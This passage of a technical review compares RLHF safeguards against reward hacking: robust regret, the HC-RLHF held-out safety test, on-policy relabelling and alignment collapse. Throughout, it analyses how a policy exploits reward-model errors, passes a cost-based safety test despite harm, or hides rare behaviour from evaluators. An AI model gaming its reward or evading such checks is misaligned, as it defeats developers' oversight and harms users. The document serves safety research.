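At η = 2, maximising the worst-case value ignores the scores, while minimising regret still mostly avoids the worst response. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the regret method earns at least as much true reward as the value method. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top-scoring response is better than either method, and the theorem doesn't cover the errors that cause reward hacking.

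If the true reward lies in the set, the policy's true regret cannot exceed the worst-case regret. This bound can be too weak to prevent harm. In the one-in-a-million example, the learned reward is wrong by 21 on the bad response and correct on all the others, so η = 21 is just large enough to include the true reward. By the formula above, always giving the bad response has a worst-case regret of 1, while never giving it has a worst-case regret of 41, because the bad response might be worth 41. The exact solution therefore always gives the bad response. Its true regret of 1 is within the bound, but it is also the highest possible, because true rewards in this example range only from −1 to 0. Maximising the worst-case value with the same budget would spread probability evenly over all responses and make the bad one very rare.

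Nobody can confirm that the true reward lies in the set, because the condition covers every possible response to every prompt. A single unsampled response with an error above η violates it. Small errors also add up, so an average error of 0.01 over a million responses requires a budget of 10,000. The practical algorithm uses a small group of sampled responses and rescales the budget to match, so its budget doesn't directly bound the total error in the theory.

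The algorithm adds a bonus to each sampled response's learned reward, based on how strongly the adversary would favour that response. It also raises the budget as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows, because reward errors probably grow too. Wang and colleagues justify this with an inequality that bounds the mean error by the KL divergence plus a term for errors under the reference policy. They treat the second term as a constant, but its value is unknown and depends heavily on rare, large errors.

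The policy in the experiments was a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters, and a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward. The learned reward agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the point where each method's gold reward peaked. Gains are measured from the starting model and averaged over five seeds. GRPO, the algorithm that the regret method modifies, scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

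| Method | Gain in gold reward | Gain in learned reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, with adaptive budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, with the bonus on one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The adaptive version did best, but a simpler version did worse than plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues didn't include a KL penalty in the training loss, so these results don't show whether the method beats a well-tuned KL penalty. They also used the gold model to estimate the initial budget and tune other settings. A developer would need a similarly trusted measure of quality to tune the method and to stop training at the peak, since all the methods could get worse after drifting too far.

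### A safety test that can reject the model

Testing the finished policy removes the need to predict how optimisation will change it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this, called HC-RLHF. It trains a reward model on human comparisons of which response is more helpful, and a cost model on a second set of comparisons of which response is more harmful. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

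The developer sets aside some prompts for the test and trains on the rest. Training maximises the reward while keeping the mean cost below a chosen limit by a safety margin. The margin is deliberately large because a policy that barely satisfies the limit during training may fail on new prompts. The trained policy then answers the m held-out prompts, and the developer computes

mean cost + t · (standard deviation of cost)/√m,

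where t is the quantile of Student's t distribution for the chosen confidence level. If this upper bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. For example, with 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the mean cost on the test must be at least 0.10 below the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the algorithm has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy whose mean cost exceeds the limit. It can return such a policy only when the upper bound is too low, which happens with probability at most δ. The test samples from the trained policy itself, so the result needs no coverage assumption. It also holds regardless of how the policy was trained.

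The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, including runs that return nothing, so it doesn't mean that a model that passes is safe with probability 1 − δ. If training always produces unsafe models, every model that passes is unsafe. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If a developer tests ten unsafe models on fresh prompts and each has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

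The theorem assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable with a large number of prompts unless a few extreme costs dominate. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality would remove this assumption if costs are bounded, and clipping can enforce a bound. However, this would widen the margin in the example from 0.10 to 0.68 if costs had a range of 40. The theorem also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail if language changes or users try to evade safeguards. A developer can monitor new prompts for such changes, but only after release.

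A more serious limitation is that the bound covers the learned cost, not true harm. If the cost model gives low scores to confident medical errors, a policy that often makes them can pass the safety test. The zero point of the cost is also arbitrary, because comparisons fix scores only up to a constant, so adding 5 to every cost could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF, the earlier method that HC-RLHF builds on, adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

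A limit on the mean cost also lets safe responses offset harmful ones. If 1% of responses have a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −5, the mean is −4.75, which is below a limit of zero. The policy satisfies the limit even though the cost model assigns a positive cost to every harmful response.

A developer could fix both problems by having people label the held-out responses as harmful or not and setting a limit on the harmful share. If labellers found no harm in 4,000 responses, the true rate of harmful responses would be below 0.075% with 95% confidence. The guarantee would then depend on the labellers recognising harm, which they may not do if the policy can make its errors hard for them to detect.

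The experiments leave the rejection step largely untested. In 30 trials with a limit of zero and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, but every candidate passed the test. Zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with five cost limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result comes from a single trial.

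These results all rely on the learned cost, so GPT-4's judgements are more independent evidence about harm. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time, with ties on the rest. HC-RLHF's responses therefore tended to be less harmful, but passing the safety test didn't make every response safer.

### New labels during training

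HC-RLHF can reject a policy that exploits a reward error, but it doesn't correct the error. Online or iterated RLHF is meant to correct such errors by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model or policy on them.

In the one-in-a-million example at β = 1, the original comparisons will probably contain no bad responses. But after one round of training, the policy gives the bad response 99.8% of the time, so labellers will see it. If they compare 100 of the policy's responses with responses from the reference policy, they should prefer the ordinary response about 73% of the time. From those comparisons, we can estimate the bad response's relative reward as −1, give or take about 0.23. Retraining from the reference policy with this value makes the bad response rarer than it was at the start.

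The choice of pairs matters because, if both responses came from the new policy, only about one pair in 240 would include an ordinary response. The other pairs would compare the bad response with itself.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains why this works more generally. After a large enough first batch, the updated policy is closer to the target policy and produces more informative comparisons. The next update is therefore more accurate, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Let C be the paper's version of the coverage coefficient and ε the permitted error in the policy's parameters. A method limited to the initial data needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about

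max{R²/ε², C · ln(R/ε)},

where R bounds the size of the parameters. With C = 1 million, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 100 million comparisons against 4.6 million.

Later progress therefore requires far fewer labels when new ones are collected, but the first batch must still be of order C. The theorem also assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, and that the labels follow the true preferences. If the labels come from a flawed judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences instead.

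In practice the judge is often another model, because collecting human labels in every round is slow and expensive. The same paper tested on-policy DPO with labels from reward models. On the Reddit summarisation task, performance kept improving over five rounds of on-policy training, but levelled off and then got worse when training used only the first round's data. With Llama 3 8B on general chat, three on-policy rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. The off-policy model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%).

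### How retraining can preserve errors

More rounds of RLHF don't always correct the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a feedback loop, called alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model, and retraining the reward model on the resulting responses makes the error worse.

Their analysis treats training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then fits the data that the policy produced. Changing the policy affects its expected reward in two ways. It changes which responses the policy gives, and it changes the next reward model and so the scores of all responses. Standard methods follow only the first effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that accounting for both is equivalent to optimising

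r̂(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩,

where g is the direction in which changing the reward model's parameters would most increase the policy's average score, and I(x, y) is how those parameters would shift if the response had more weight in the training data. If labellers would correct an overrated response and the correction would lower scores generally, the second term is negative, which makes the response less attractive before retraining.

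Computing this term exactly is too expensive for a large model. A simpler version subtracts

γ · (r̂ − r) · ‖∇r̂‖²,

where r is the true reward, γ sets the strength, and the gradient is with respect to the reward model's parameters. But a developer who knew r wouldn't need the correction. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also estimate the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its last update. If retraining lowered a response's score, they take this as a sign that the score was too high and deduct more. An error that retraining never touches produces no such sign.

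The two versions performed quite differently in a test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy generated eight candidates per prompt and trained on the one with the best adjusted score, while a frozen Llama model supplied the "true" preferences. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 TruthfulQA prompts. Excluding ties, the version that used the true preferences beat standard iterated training 63.2% of the time, and the version a developer could use beat it 54.6% of the time (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). The paper's one-sided test gives p = 0.029 for the second result, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06, and neither accounts for differences between training runs.

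Collapse depends partly on the reward model. In Gauthier and colleagues' small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. A larger reward model greatly improved standard iterated training. This makes sense because a reward model that cannot represent the true reward may introduce one error while correcting another. The theory assumes that the reward model's training loss has a single minimum, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

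### Behaviour too rare to sample

Sampling from the current policy reveals a bad response once training has made it common, but it reveals much less about behaviour that remains rare. The table assumes that samples are independent and that labellers always recognise the behaviour.

| Rate under the current policy | Chance that 10,000 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases in a billion responses |
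|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 | 1,000 |

Training can therefore make a behaviour a thousand times more common, from one in a billion to one in a million, and a round of 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no examples of it. If the reward model overrates the behaviour, later rounds may amplify it until labellers see it. But if training stops first, the developer releases the model without knowing about the behaviour. An agent could also cause serious harm while the developer is still collecting samples.

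Exploration methods look for responses that the data cover poorly. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses an optimistic objective, which favours rarely tried responses because their reward might be high. The paper proves that, when the reward is linear in known features, total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate for a method that labels one new pair per round and then refits the reward and the policy. For KL-regularised training, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* also uses optimism and obtains regret that grows only logarithmically.

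These results show that the policy improves on average, but they don't rule out serious mistakes during learning. With a million rounds and a constant of 1, √T allows a total regret of 1,000, which could come from 1,000 responses that are each one unit worse than the best. Optimism may cause such mistakes because it favours uncertain responses, which pessimism avoids. A bad draft is acceptable when a labeller reads it, but not when an agent acts on it.

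Some theorems do not require sampling each response. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) reports that online RLHF can get within ε of the best policy using about 1/ε² samples, regardless of the number of possible responses. The bound applies only when ε is below a threshold, and it concerns average value, which a one-in-a-million behaviour affects little.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also proposes drawing half of the samples from a fixed distribution chosen to cover every direction in the feature space. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of samples no longer depends on coverage. This works because the learner can predict the reward of a rare response without seeing it, as long as that reward follows from features the response shares with sampled ones. A developer can test such predictions on sampled responses,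 but a rare response may be harmful because of something the features leave out.

### The three safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Main assumption | Guarantee if it holds | What a developer can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret (Wang and colleagues) | The true reward is within the error budget for every prompt, counting all possible responses | True regret is no higher than the minimised worst-case regret, which may still be large | Errors on sampled responses, given a trusted measure of quality, but not the total over all responses |
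| HC-RLHF (Chittepu and colleagues) | The test's statistical conditions hold and prompts don't change. For safety, the learned cost must also match true harm | The procedure returns a policy with a mean learned cost above the limit with probability at most δ | The cost on held-out prompts and its agreement with human judgements, but not future prompts or harms that people miss |
| New labels during training | Samples include the behaviours that matter, labels reflect the true reward, and the model can represent it | Average performance approaches that of the target policy as labels accumulate | Label quality and how often sampled behaviours occur, but not behaviours much rarer than one in the number of samples |
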